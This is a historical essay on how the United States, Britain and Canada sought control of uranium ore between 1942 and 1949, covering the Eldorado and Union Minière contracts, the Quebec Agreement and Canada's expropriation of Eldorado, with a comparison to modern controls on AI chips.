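# Allied control of uranium supplies, 1942 to 1949, and the comparison with AI chips

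## Why uranium was scarce and who held it in 1942

Between 1942 and 1949 the United States, Britain and Canada tried to gain control of the world's uranium, the one raw material essential to an atomic bomb. They bought up ore, Canada took over a mining company, and American and British officials sought exclusive rights in other countries. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949. The episode is relevant today because governments restrict trade in AI chips, the processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models, in the hope that controlling the hardware will let them control the technology.

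In 1942, the Allies could reach little high-grade uranium ore that had already been mined. Uranium itself is not especially rare, and traces of it occur in ordinary rock all over the world.

### Why a bomb took tons of uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project from September 1942, explained the physics to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in the memorandum *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945). Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. When a neutron strikes an atom of U-235, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. An atom of U-238 may instead absorb the neutron and turn into plutonium, an element that is not mined. Either U-235 or plutonium can serve as the explosive, and in 1942 producing either one required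 natural uranium.

The U-235 route requires separating two isotopes that behave identically in chemical reactions, so the methods rely on their small difference in weight. In gas diffusion, pumps drive a uranium gas through many porous membranes, which let the lighter molecules through slightly more readily. The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve into a separate receiver. Thermal diffusion holds a uranium liquid between a hot and a cold surface until the top of the column becomes slightly richer in U-235. The first uranium bomb used about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing that much would have taken roughly 8.3 metric tons of natural uranium even if the plants had recovered all the U-235, and in practice they left a good deal of it behind.

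Making plutonium took more uranium. Workers stacked graphite into a "pile" (an early nuclear reactor) and loaded cylinders of natural uranium into tubes that ran through it. The splitting U-235 kept the chain reaction going and converted some of the surrounding U-238 into plutonium, while the graphite slowed the neutrons so that the U-238 did not absorb too many of them. After about three months, the workers removed the cylinders and extracted the plutonium chemically. Producing the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in one bomb required irradiating about 24 metric tons of uranium. A pile also cannot sustain a chain reaction below a certain size, so the operators needed a full load of uranium before they could make any plutonium.

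In 1942 nobody knew how much uranium the whole project would need. The army's first target was 1,700 short tons of uranium oxide (U3O8, the form in which uranium was traded), containing about 1,300 metric tons of uranium, by the middle of 1944. The ceramics industry, the main buyer before the war, used about 150 short tons of oxide a year, so the army wanted more than eleven years' worth of the industry's supply within two years.

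### A by-product of radium

Most uranium was sold to potters and glassmakers, who used its oxide as a colouring, and to photographers, who used a uranium salt. Pitchblende, the rich black ore, gets its name from a German phrase for worthless rock, according to the BBC's *The forgotten mine that built the atomic bomb* (2021).

Mining companies dug the ore for its radium, which doctors used to treat cancer and manufacturers put in luminous paint. Radium forms as uranium decays, so the two always occur together, but an old ore body holds only about one gram of radium for every three metric tons of uranium. CIM Magazine, a Canadian mining periodical, cites an October 1931 paper that put the price of radium at about $70,000 a gram, when emeralds and rubies cost around $5,000. The Government of Canada gives a lower average for the period, US$60,000 a gram.

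Radium companies sold radium by the gram and were left with tons of uranium. The company refining Canadian ore at Port Hope, Ontario, planned in the late 1930s to produce over 100 grams of radium a year. At the natural ratio of radium to uranium, that meant processing about 300 metric tons of uranium a year, most of which had no buyer. The radium trade had unintentionally built up the kind of stock a bomb programme would need. Sellers still wanted the radium during the war. According to a Department of Energy summary of one contract with African Metals, the sales company for the Congolese ore, the American government bought the uranium while the seller kept title to the radium in it, as was often the case.

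### The mines and their owners

The richest deposit lay at Shinkolobwe, in the south of the Belgian Congo. Prospectors found it in 1915, and the Belgian company Union Minière began mining there in 1921 and shipped the best ore to a refinery at Olen in Belgium. Much of that ore was at least 65 per cent uranium oxide. After the war American officials considered 0.3 per cent a good find, and even the waste heaps at Shinkolobwe reached 20 per cent. Such rich ore, helped by cheap labour, let the Belgians undersell everyone, and by 1931 they had what CIM Magazine's sources describe as practically a monopoly of radium. Scientific American's *A (Radioactive) Cut in the Earth That Will Not Stay Closed* recounts that Union Minière paid local men the equivalent of twenty cents a day and housed them eight to a hut, behind barbed wire that kept them in until their contracts ran out.

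Union Minière stopped work at Shinkolobwe in 1936 and 1937 with plenty of ore still in the ground. Demand for radium had fallen, and the company had about thirty years' supply on hand. The mine then flooded. Edgar Sengier, the company's director, saw no profit in pumping it out, according to the National Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse, Staten Island, New York*. That left only the stock above ground in 1942, part in the Congo and part in a New York warehouse to which Sengier had shipped it in 1940.

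Canada had the second mine. Two government surveyors noted uranium on the shore of Great Bear Lake, close to the Arctic Circle, in 1900. On 16 May 1930, Gilbert LaBine of Eldorado Gold Mines found a vein of pitchblende and silver there, and the company started mining it for radium in 1932. The refinery at Port Hope was 4,000 miles away by the shipping route, and Eldorado had to run its own aircraft and boats to reach the mine. High radium prices could cover these costs, but prices fell. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* reports that the firm did not prosper in radium, and that only the sudden importance of uranium, its waste product, rescued it from near-bankruptcy. The mine closed in 1940, when the war disrupted the radium markets. By then much of its uranium lay in tailings, the crushed rock left over after processing, which the company had dumped in nearby lakes.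 Those tailings held more uranium than the fresh ore of any Canadian mine that opened later.

Both closures, then, were commercial. Neither deposit had run out, and no government had ordered anything.

Joachimsthal, in the mountains of western Czechoslovakia, was the oldest and smallest of the three. Miners had worked it for uranium since about 1850, and the Curies used its pitchblende in the research that led to radium. One post-war American study, archived online by ICAAD, put its pre-war output at fifteen to twenty tons of oxide a year (presumably short tons, since the study relies on American yearbooks) and judged that its owners could not raise that by much. At that rate, meeting the American target of 1942 would have taken most of a century. But Germany controlled the mine, having annexed the district in October 1938. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939),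 written the following summer, Einstein reported that the Germans had stopped selling its uranium. He ranked the Congo first among the world's sources, followed by Canada and the former Czechoslovakia, which had "some good ore", and then the United States, which had only very poor ores in moderate quantities.

Those low-grade American ores were on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium made up only a small share of the rock, so a refiner had to process far more rock for each pound of oxide. In 1942 few people would have considered these ores a serious rival to the Congo's.

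Estimates of uranium reserves were uncertain. Groves told Stimson in 1945 that the Congo deposits were much richer and larger than the others. According to the study in the ICAAD archive, Canada's reserves were probably considerably larger than the Congo's. Groves's ranking deserves more trust, because he worked with an eminent geologist and knew what was actually being shipped, while the study cites published yearbooks and a magazine article. Still, the disagreement shows how little anyone outside the project could know about the total.

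Two companies, Belgium's Union Minière and Canada's Eldorado, dominated the pre-war uranium market, and in 1939 they agreed to share it 60 to 40. In early 1942 Union Minière answered to the Belgian government in exile in London, and its mine was in a colony that had stayed on the Allied side. Eldorado was a struggling private firm in an Allied country. Germany controlled the mines at Joachimsthal and, since overrunning Belgium in May 1940, whatever uranium Union Minière had left at Olen.

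### The Allied bomb projects and the Quebec Agreement

Britain took the bomb seriously before the United States did. In 1939 Einstein thought such a weapon might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in England, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure U-235 would be light enough. The British project that followed was code-named Tube Alloys, and the International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of US-UK Agreement about Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) dates its development from 1941. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942 under the Army Corps of Engineers. Britain had the early theory but, as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) points out, it could not pay for a full programme while fighting for survival, so the plants would be built in the United States.

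The United States and Britain had exchanged scientific results informally, but the Americans came to think they were giving more than they received and suspended the exchange. It resumed only after Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five articles. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent. In the fourth article, Britain accepted that the US President would set the terms for sharing any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States bore the heavy cost of production.

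The fifth article set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Its American members were Stimson and the two scientists who oversaw wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and C. D. Howe, the Minister of Munitions and Supply, represented Canada. The committee was to agree the programme of work in the United States and Britain, keep it under review, settle disputes over the agreement, and allocate "materials, apparatus and plant, in limited supply". Scientists working on the same problem could share their findings freely, but information about the design and running of large plants could be shared only by special arrangement.

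Canada did not sign the agreement. On the day it was signed, Churchill sent a copy to the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, and told him that Roosevelt had accepted Howe as a member, in a letter now held by the Churchill Archives Centre. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* lists only two parties and shows that Britain published the text as a command paper in 1954, eleven years after the signing.

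The five articles of the Quebec Agreement don't mention uranium ore or set rules for who should own it, who should buy it abroad or how the partners should divide it after the war. They only give the Combined Policy Committee the power to allocate scarce materials. That was a weak basis for a uranium policy, given that the best ore belonged to a Belgian company. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a further agreement creating the Combined Development Trust to acquire uranium and thorium abroad under the committee's direction.

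### Chokepoints, supply and denial

A chokepoint is a step or input that a technology needs, that few parties control and that is hard to replace. Uranium in 1942 met the first condition, since both kinds of bomb began with it. It almost fully met the second, since two companies and the German state held nearly all the developed deposits of rich ore. It is less clear that uranium met the third, and the answer depends on what a government wants the chokepoint for.

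A government may try to control an input to secure enough for its own programme, or to deny it to a rival even if the government doesn't need it. Britain's first move was nearly pure denial. When Sengier visited London in May 1939, the government had no bomb project. Its advisers warned him of the danger if his ore reached the Germans, and it bought a single ton. Three months later, Einstein urged Roosevelt to have someone attend to securing ore for the United States, which was a request for supply. The German ban on Czech sales could have served either aim, and an outside observer could not tell which. Einstein took it as a hint that German physicists were working on uranium.

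Groves's memorandum contains both aims. He first justifies buying ore from the Congo as a way to keep the war from practically depleting the known sources in the United States and Canada. He then describes the agreement with Belgium as part of a policy of "gaining control of uranium ores throughout the world", which goes well beyond what any bomb programme needed. Susan Williams, a historian of the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine, also describes both aims in *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from her book in The Conversation. She writes that the United States wanted all of the mine's uranium for itself and was determined that none should reach Nazi Germany or, later, the Soviet Union.

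A single purchase can both secure supply and deny it to a rival, so officials easily confused the two aims, which succeed under very different conditions. A buyer has secured supply once enough ore is in the warehouse, even if other ore exists elsewhere. Denial has to work everywhere and indefinitely, and it fails if the rival finds one adequate deposit at home, captures a stock, or decides that poor ore will do.

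The Americans were able to use poor ore. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 10,000 short tons of uranium oxide. About 68 per cent came from the Congo, 13 per cent from the Colorado Plateau, whose ores Einstein had dismissed, and 11 per cent from Great Bear Lake.

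## The American contracts of 1942

The United States got its first uranium for the bomb through ordinary purchase orders with the two companies that had any to sell, Eldorado in Canada and African Metals, which sold Union Minière's ore from the Congo. Until the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the three allied governments had no common body to allocate uranium, so it went to whichever buyer signed first.

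### The ore on Staten Island

In 1940 Sengier shipped about 1,200 short tons of ore, half of Union Minière's stock from Shinkolobwe. The ore went into a three-storey warehouse on Staten Island, near the Bayonne Bridge, in barrels labelled as uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. According to the National Park Service, Sengier wanted to keep the ore from the Germans and protect his company's property, and he also hoped for a better price than the British and French had offered him.

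The ore in the barrels was 65 per cent uranium oxide, which came to about 780 short tons of oxide, nearly half the target the army would soon set. For two years Sengier found no buyer in the American government. Shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a State Department official came to him looking for cobalt. Sengier suggested that the government take an interest in his uranium instead, but the official did not pursue it. The bomb project was secret, and the official may well have known nothing about it.

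The scientists who did know about it had already tried to reach an agreement with the Belgian company Union Minière in early June 1940. Wagner's *Canada and the Atomic Bomb* quotes the US Army's official history on the failure of that attempt, which left American uranium research dependent on Canada.

### Eldorado's three contracts

Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium, ordered about eight tons of oxide from Eldorado in the spring of 1941 for preliminary experiments. Larger orders followed once the United States was at war. *Use of Canadian Uranium* (Edwards, 1998) reprints passages from the official histories that trace these orders. Less than a month after Pearl Harbor, an American planning board began a survey of strategic materials. It found that Eldorado had 300 tons of concentrate (unrefined ore with much of the waste rock removed) at Port Hope, and that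 the mine at Great Bear Lake could produce up to 300 tons of good ore a year if it reopened. A month later the board recommended buying 200 tons of oxide.

Vannevar Bush approved a smaller order, for 60 short tons of oxide, which Eldorado received in early March 1942. It was still enough to justify reopening the mine. The company began shipping 15 tons a month in May, well before the mine was producing again. According to Robert Bothwell, whom Eldorado commissioned to write its history, workers cleared up piles of oxide in the refinery yard, began emptying the silos and sent on concentrates that had built up at Waterways, Alberta, on the route south from the lake.

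This oxide, which the official American account of 1945 called "grossly impure", could not be used in a reactor until it was purified, because many impurities absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. The Mallinckrodt Chemical Company in St Louis worked out how to purify it in bulk to a standard that chemists seldom reached even in a laboratory. Canadian uranium then went into the pile at the University of Chicago in which Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

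The second contract, for 350 short tons of oxide, dates from 16 July 1942. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who became second in command of the Manhattan Project, had told the army's engineering contractor, Stone and Webster, to buy enough for the year ahead. On 22 December Eldorado signed a third contract, for 500 tons. Delivery was to start as soon as the company had completed the 350-ton order and finish by the end of 1944. The three contracts totaled 910 short tons. Together with the roughly 780 tons in the Staten Island barrels, that made almost exactly the army's target of 1,700.

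The mine had trouble keeping up. To restart it, LaBine needed another 150 men almost immediately, and regular flights to supply them. Eldorado asked the Americans to deliver two Lockheed aircraft nine months early. Supplies were getting through by July 1942, but the lake kept flooding the workings. In August 1943, the mine's best month, its concentrates contained 80,000 pounds of oxide, or 40 short tons. By December the monthly figure had fallen to 18,454 pounds, a little over nine tons. Eldorado's managers tried hard to hide the decline from the Americans, but an American army geologist noticed it. He reported in early 1944 that the mine was about 27 tons of oxide behind and would probably miss its commitments unless output rose considerably.

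### Boris Pregel and the export licence

The army found the Staten Island ore through Boris Pregel, Eldorado's sales agent in the United States, who tried to buy it for Eldorado in the summer of 1942. C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister, described the plan in a letter of 29 August. He wrote that Eldorado had arranged to buy 500 tons of Congo ore held in the United States, at about 68 per cent oxide, and could have a further 700 tons from the same source. The two lots made up all of Sengier's stock. Howe expected the purchase to give Eldorado what it needed for its current contract with the US Army. The 500 tons of ore contained about 340 tons of oxide, close to the 350 tons required by the July contract.

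So the army was about to receive Belgian uranium from a Canadian company, after the ore had travelled from New York to Ontario and back. This made business sense for the company, which had a large order and a mine that was barely running, while the richest ore in the world sat unsold a train journey from Eldorado's refinery.

But the ore could not leave the United States without an export licence. In Bothwell's account, the application reached the State Department in August, and someone there thought the army might be interested. The National Park Service says Sengier himself applied, in the autumn. In both accounts, word then reached Nichols, who arranged in September to buy the Staten Island ore and the stocks still in Africa. The routine application got the army's attention within days, after Sengier's own suggestion to the State Department had led nowhere.

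The contract with African Metals, dated 8 December 1942, covered about 2,100 short tons of ore at 65 per cent oxide and another 1,000 tons at 20 per cent. The larger quantity matches Bothwell's estimate of the ore Union Minière had above ground, with 1,200 tons in New York and about 900 in the Congo or on the way to the Atlantic coast. Enemy action sank two of the ships carrying ore under this contract.

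These were commercial dealings, and the correspondence was commercial in tone. On 6 November 1942 African Metals Corporation (1942) wrote to Major Thomas Crenshaw, who ran the army's uranium buying, to confirm a conversation from the day before. The company gave him an option until the end of the month on about 106 short tons of boxed sodium uranate, a processed uranium salt, and the army bought it.

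### The refinery at Port Hope

By the end of 1942 the Americans owned a great deal of rich ore, but it had to be refined into oxide before anyone could use it. Only Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope could do this quickly. In November the army sent Eldorado a trial lot of 100 tons of 65 per cent ore, and refining began a month later.

The Manhattan District History, the project's in-house record, gives the plant's capacity at that point as no more than 30 short tons of oxide a month. At that rate, the Staten Island ore alone would have taken more than two years to process. Eldorado expanded the plant at its own expense. According to the figures Wagner quotes, it reached 100 tons a month by February 1943 and later 150, though the 150-ton figure applied only when the plant was running on 65 per cent African ore.

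The refinery at Port Hope was a tighter bottleneck than the mine at Great Bear Lake. When the mine fell behind, the refinery could process ore from the Congo instead. The army had no substitute for the refinery at the time, so a delay there would have held up both Canadian and Congolese ore.

The two ores needed quite different treatment, so Eldorado and the army agreed to process the Belgian ore first. They suspended work on the 350-ton contract, which also delayed the 500-ton contract that was to follow it. In May 1943 Eldorado still owed 195 tons on the July contract. It planned to return to Canadian ore at the end of the year and work off the balance at about a ton a day, which would have taken until the summer of 1944. The Americans also had some lower-grade Belgian concentrate that they wanted refined.

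The rates largely explain the army's preference. A ton a day is about 30 tons a month, and the same plant could produce several times as much from rich Congo ore, though some of that gap may be because the Canadian mine could send so little. Price mattered less. The army paid roughly $1.05 to $1.40 a pound for the oxide in its richer Congo ore, and Eldorado charged about 69 cents a pound to refine it, so the finished oxide cost around $2. The Canadian contracts signed up to the end of 1946 averaged about $2.20 a pound, although the last of them allowed up to $4.20.

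Port Hope refined only part of the army's Congo ore, although Groves wrote in his memoirs that all of it eventually went through there. According to the project's own figures, Port Hope had produced about 1,832 short tons of oxide from African ore by 1 January 1947, roughly a quarter of what the Congo had supplied. American firms also refined Congo ore. In May 1943 the army was already arranging for a plant at Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, to process a batch of about 100 long tons. Port Hope was indispensable in late 1942 and early 1943, when the army was in the greatest hurry and had no other plant ready. After that the Americans had alternatives, and building a refinery takes much less time than finding a deposit.

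### The complaint from London and Ottawa

In June 1942, before there were any large contracts, British representatives asked Mackenzie King to bring Eldorado under government control, partly to stop the allies from bidding up the price of Canadian uranium. The Canadian government secretly began buying a majority of the company's shares. Bush and Roosevelt approved. On 22 July C. J. Mackenzie, the president of Canada's National Research Council, assured Bush that Howe was "most willing and anxious" to see the output allocated in a way that suited all three governments.

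But nobody set up a procedure for allocating it, and the US Army went on buying. Eldorado's contracts with the army were exclusive. By the end of December they committed the company to deliver 850 short tons of oxide on top of the 60 it had already supplied. (Wilfrid Eggleston, the official historian of Canada's atomic energy company, puts the total at about 700.)

The contracts became a grievance in January 1943, when scientific cooperation broke down. On 2 January James Conant wrote to Mackenzie that the United States would restrict the exchange of information, reasoning that neither Britain nor Canada could produce plutonium or U-235 in time to use in the war. The British now had to consider building a bomb without American help. They would need Canadian uranium to do so, but found that Canada's output was already committed to the US Army. Churchill raised the wider dispute with Roosevelt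 at Casablanca, and word reached Ottawa in February that the two leaders had agreed on "one hundred per cent cooperation". Mackenzie noted in his journal that he did not know what that meant. Churchill tried again in Washington in May, but nothing changed.

Ottawa was in an embarrassing position. Eggleston, in Edwards's excerpts, writes that for a time the Canadian government could not even find out what LaBine and his colleagues had signed. Some of the other evidence is hard to reconcile with this. Howe knew in August 1942 that Eldorado planned to buy Congo ore for an American contract. The military historian C. P. Stacey, whom Wagner quotes, concluded that from 15 July 1942 LaBine was quite prepared to carry out any instruction the government gave him. Both accounts can be true if the government could direct Eldorado but did not. If ministers never told the company to clear its contracts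 with them, they could easily have lost track of what it was selling. Eggleston himself remarks that Canada "held all the cards" in a showdown, since it could take over the company whenever it chose.

Mackenzie took the complaint to Groves in New York on 6 July 1943. He said the Americans had put Canada in a difficult position by tying up Eldorado's ore and oxide. He also asked for uranium oxide for research at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Groves answered that his own programme was very tight, and that giving the Canadians as much as they wanted might cause it difficulties. He proposed increasing output at both the refinery and the mine so that there would be enough for everyone. Less than two weeks later, he and Nichols were in Ottawa to work out the details.

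On 28 July, Howe informed LaBine that the government was taking delivery of all uranium ore produced in Canada, for resale to the governments that needed it, and that Eldorado must from then on deliver only on Mackenzie's orders. Three weeks later, the Quebec Agreement transferred such decisions to the Combined Policy Committee.

Groves bought Canadian uranium to supply a programme that could not get enough, and nothing in the record suggests that he meant to keep it from the British. But his contracts with the only Commonwealth producer that could deliver ran to the end of 1944, and for the British this had much the same effect as denying them uranium, without any embargo or threat.

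### Where the uranium came from

The Manhattan District History confirms that the project had acquired about 10,000 short tons (9,100 metric tons) of uranium oxide by 1 January 1947. The shares it gives for the three main sources differ slightly from those in the first row of the table, as do the shares given by William Chenoweth, who wrote about the project's uranium purchases in a mining trade magazine in 1998.

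| Count, to the end of the project | Congo | Colorado Plateau | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide acquired | 68.3% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| Material delivered, Manhattan District History, quoted by Wagner | 72% | 14% | 9% |
| Chenoweth's count in pounds, quoted by Edwards | about 70% | 14% | about 12% |

The gap between the first two rows probably comes from uranium that Eldorado had sold but not yet delivered. The Manhattan District History records contracts for 1,137 short tons of Canadian oxide but deliveries of only 921. For Colorado, *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* gives 2,698,000 pounds of oxide, or 1,349 short tons. Comparing the Colorado figure with the 1,137 tons contracted gives the proportions in the first row, and comparing it with the 921 tons delivered gives nearly those in the second. Canada's share of the uranium delivered was therefore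 closer to 9 per cent than 11.

On any of these counts, the Canadian mine supplied about a tenth of the total. This was less than the vanadium mills of the Colorado Plateau supplied, where the army recovered uranium mainly from discarded tailings. C. J. Mackenzie, who had good reason to emphasize Canada's part, said after Hiroshima that the project had not depended entirely on Canadian ore and that the Americans might have built a bomb without it.

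The percentages understate Canada's contribution in 1942. Eldorado's oxide was available when the army had hardly any other, and a ton delivered that summer was more useful to the project than a ton delivered in 1946. Much of that early oxide, however, came from Eldorado's prewar stocks. For a year or two, control of the mine gave Ottawa a say in how the allies shared scarce uranium. That control could have delayed the Americans, but it could not have stopped them while they had the Congo's ore. To get more of that ore, the Americans needed Union Minière to reopen Shinkolobwe, and in 1944 they and the British sought an agreement with the Belgian government.

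## Canada's takeover of Eldorado, 1942 to 1944

C. D. Howe was wondering who should own Eldorado before the British raised the question. In April 1942 he invited Gilbert LaBine, the company's president, to Ottawa to discuss an American order for uranium oxide. Wilfrid Eggleston, whom Edwards excerpts, writes that Howe immediately questioned whether it was wise to leave such a material exclusively in private hands. The Canadian government first tried to buy the company's shares in secret, then openly took ownership of all of them in January 1944.

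### The British proposal

On 15 June 1942 Malcolm MacDonald, the British high commissioner in Ottawa, brought Michael Perrin of Tube Alloys and the physicist G. P. Thomson to see Mackenzie King. According to King's diary, the British wanted "the acquisition of some property in Canada" to prevent price competition over a mineral used in explosives. Perrin then described a weapon of immense destructive force and mentioned that atomic energy would also affect industrial power later on. The visitors told King that the first country to have such a weapon would win the war. Perrin remembered a look of "absolute horror and panic" coming over King's face.

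King referred the British to Howe and C. J. Mackenzie. At that second meeting, the British suggested acquiring control of Eldorado for themselves and the Americans, a bolder step than a Canadian purchase. Bothwell likens this to placing a small, autonomous piece of the two bomb projects on Canadian soil. Howe did not reject the idea, and those present concluded that the three governments would eventually control the company together, if the Americans approved.

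Bothwell calls Howe's agreement the most surprising thing about the proposal, which would have given two foreign governments a share in running a Canadian mine. Canada had no bomb programme that would benefit. Howe may have agreed because the word "eventually" committed him to very little. Meanwhile, somebody had to buy the company, and only Ottawa could do that without attracting attention.

King approved a simpler plan. Howe, Mackenzie and the British told him they all favoured the government "not only controlling, but owning" the deposit, and asked him to authorize "getting the majority of shares from the owner". He told them to go ahead at once, provided they informed the Americans. Mackenzie saw Vannevar Bush in Washington on 19 June. Bush thought Canada should proceed, and wanted the three countries to agree on how to control uranium after the war. On 15 July he wrote to Mackenzie that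 Roosevelt "agrees that we should encourage the Canadians to go ahead".

By then the plan no longer included shared ownership, at least in the correspondence that Eggleston quotes. When Mackenzie wrote back a week later, he offered the partners a say in who received the uranium and did not mention shares. Britain and the United States had wanted control of the company mainly to have that say, so they lost little as long as Canada kept its word. A year later, the Quebec Agreement also covered allocation but not ownership.

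### The secret share purchases

The cabinet funded the takeover through an Order in Council, which needs no vote in Parliament. According to an exhibition caption by Toronto Metropolitan University, a secret order of 15 July 1942 set aside $4.9 million, about $90 million in 2024 dollars, to buy enough Eldorado stock for effective control. The next day, Eldorado signed its 350-ton contract to supply the US Army.

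The plan was to buy the shares through LaBine. A mining promoter could collect shares in his own company without attracting much comment, whereas a government buyer would have made people ask why. King's phrase "from the owner" suggests that he pictured a single seller, but Eldorado had shareholders all over the United States and Canada, according to TIME's *Radium City*, published shortly after Hiroshima. However many shares LaBine himself could sell, the government would also have had to persuade some of these people to sell without telling them the reason, and bidding eagerly for stock in a remote radium mine would have revealed it.

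The government had enough money in 1942 to buy a majority of Eldorado's shares. When it took the whole company in 1944, it paid $1.35 a share and, according to TIME, a little over $5 million in total, which implies about 3.7 million shares or slightly more. At that price, the $4.9 million set aside in 1942 would have covered nearly all of them. For a bare majority, the cabinet could have offered more than $2.60 a share.

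Published accounts differ on whether the purchases gave the state control. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *LaBine, Gilbert* reports that the government secretly bought control in 1942 and nationalized the company in 1944. *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962), an economic history, also dates the government's dominance of production and marketing to 1942. A plaque at the old mine wrongly describes the Eldorado that reopened the mine in 1942 as a federal Crown company. The order that transferred all the shares to the Crown dates from 27 January 1944.

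The order of July 1942 is good evidence that ministers wanted control and had the money for it, but it doesn't show that enough shareholders sold. Ottawa's ignorance of Eldorado's American contracts in 1943 is also hard to explain if the government held a majority of the shares. Eggleston says that ministers were reluctant to expropriate the company, but a majority shareholder has much easier remedies, such as replacing the directors and asking to see the contracts.

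However, the government's later expropriation of the company does not show that its share purchases had failed, because it might well have wanted to remove the outside shareholders to protect secrecy. Even if the government had held 60 or 70 per cent of the shares, the other shareholders could have come to meetings and asked where the uranium was going.

The Canadian government controlled Eldorado's uranium before it unquestionably controlled the company. In July 1942 it acquired a budget and a president willing to follow instructions. On 28 July 1943 it took control of where the uranium went, when Howe told LaBine to deliver only on Mackenzie's orders, an instruction that did not require owning any shares. The government gained unquestionable control of the company only in January 1944, and its earlier share purchases had probably fallen short of a majority.

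### Why Howe chose ownership

Government ownership of Eldorado added rather little to Howe's ability to supply the Allies with uranium during the war. As Minister of Munitions and Supply, he could seize private property, divert materials from civilian use and alter contracts, as Bothwell explains in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Howe, Clarence Decatur* (2009). His instruction of July 1943 shows that he could direct Eldorado's output without expropriating anyone.

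Because the government owned Eldorado's shares, it could keep control of the company after the war. Emergency powers end with the emergency or soon after it, so a mine that the government had merely requisitioned would have gone back to its shareholders. Two other wartime orders on uranium, PC 7167 and PC 7168, by contrast, stayed in force after the war only through a special act of 1947 that prolonged selected emergency measures, and the government revoked both orders at the end of that year.

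The people involved in 1942 were already thinking about the post-war years. Perrin had talked to King about industrial power, and Bush had asked for a post-war agreement on uranium. If Canada meant to take part in such an agreement, it needed a claim to the ore that would last after the war. Governments that now take stakes in chip companies face a similar choice between regulating a firm and owning part of it.

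Howe still used a temporary emergency power to give the government permanent ownership of Eldorado. The Canadian Mining Hall of Fame's *Gilbert A. LaBine*, which takes the founder's side, describes the expropriation as a war measure and calls it arbitrary. In October 1944 a further order, PC 8256, authorized the government to set up a new company under the ordinary Companies Act of 1934 and move all the old company's assets into it. After that, the state held the mine much as any parent company holds a subsidiary.

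Howe usually worked through Crown corporations, which were companies owned by the Canadian state. During the war his department set up about thirty of them to trade in scarce goods, supervise whole industries or make things such as rifles and synthetic rubber. J. Carlisle Hanson's law-journal article *The Wartime Crown Companies of Canada* explains how the minister kept control of them. The minister held almost all the shares in trust for the Crown. Each director held a share only to qualify for the post, and before he could act he had to sign a blank transfer of that share and a resignation that the board could accept at any time. The minister's contracts with the companies also gave him the right to direct their affairs at his "absolute discretion".

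Within those limits, the directors had considerable freedom. Howe told the House of Commons that he could not assemble enough staff in Ottawa to run everything his department had taken on, so he wanted businessmen to run these operations as companies. Hanson adds that managers could be less cautious under this arrangement because they did not have to answer to Parliament every day, and that secrecy surrounded some of the companies. The secrecy was limited, since the Auditor General examined each company's accounts every year and reported to Parliament.

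All of this suited a uranium business with a secret customer. It also suited the politics of Howe, an engineer who had made his money building grain elevators and who generally wanted less government interference in business in peacetime. He defended Crown corporations, in Bothwell's paraphrase, on the grounds that nobody else could do the job. That argument fits Eldorado badly, because LaBine's company was already doing the job, though not very well. The better argument was that a private owner might stop doing what Ottawa wanted after the war.

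### The expropriation and the price

On 27 January 1944 the cabinet passed PC 535, the order taking over Eldorado. The House of Commons heard about it the next day, which is why some accounts give the 27th and others the 28th. TIME described the takeover as "in perpetuity". LaBine and his colleagues stayed on, now as employees.

The government never explained why it acted that month. Production at the mine had just fallen to its lowest level of 1943. Howe had also joined the Combined Policy Committee, which first met in September 1943 and where he would have had to answer for Canadian deliveries. Either would have been a good reason to want full control of the company, but the government mentioned neither when it eventually explained the takeover.

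The directors agreed that $1.35 a share was fair, according to the parliamentary debates cited in *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry*. If TIME's total covers the whole company, private shareholders received less than $5 million, because the government would not have had to pay for shares it already owned.

On the figures of the time, the government does not seem to have underpaid for the company. TIME reports a profit of $280,000 for 1942, or about seven and a half cents for each of the 3.7 million shares, so the government paid roughly eighteen times that year's profit. The profit probably owed a lot to the American orders, since the economic history describes the business as unprofitable right up to 1942. The price does not look low against those orders either. The three contracts of 1942 came to 910 short tons of oxide, which would have brought in about $4 million at the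 average Canadian price of $2.20 a pound, before the cost of mining, flying in supplies and refining.

The shareholders had a stronger case about the mine's future value. The mine kept producing until the ore ran out in 1960, and uranium became far more valuable. In the 1950s Eldorado paid private Canadian mines an average of $10.30 a pound for their uranium, although that price included a subsidy to help them pay off their plants within five years. Those who sold at $1.35 a share gave up any part in this, and unlike the buyer, they did not know about the bomb.

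How much this should count is debatable. Nearly all the extra value came from governments that wanted uranium for weapons. Without the bomb, the shareholders would have owned a flooded radium mine near the Arctic Circle. But a seller is normally entitled to benefit when a buyer badly needs the goods, and here the buyer set the price by order while keeping its need secret. The directors' approval is also weak evidence that the deal was fair, because some of them were about to go to work for the buyer. It is also unclear how much the directors knew. Bothwell thinks it reasonable to suppose that Eldorado understood as early as 1941 that its uranium had some military use, but this doesn't show that the company knew what the uranium was worth.

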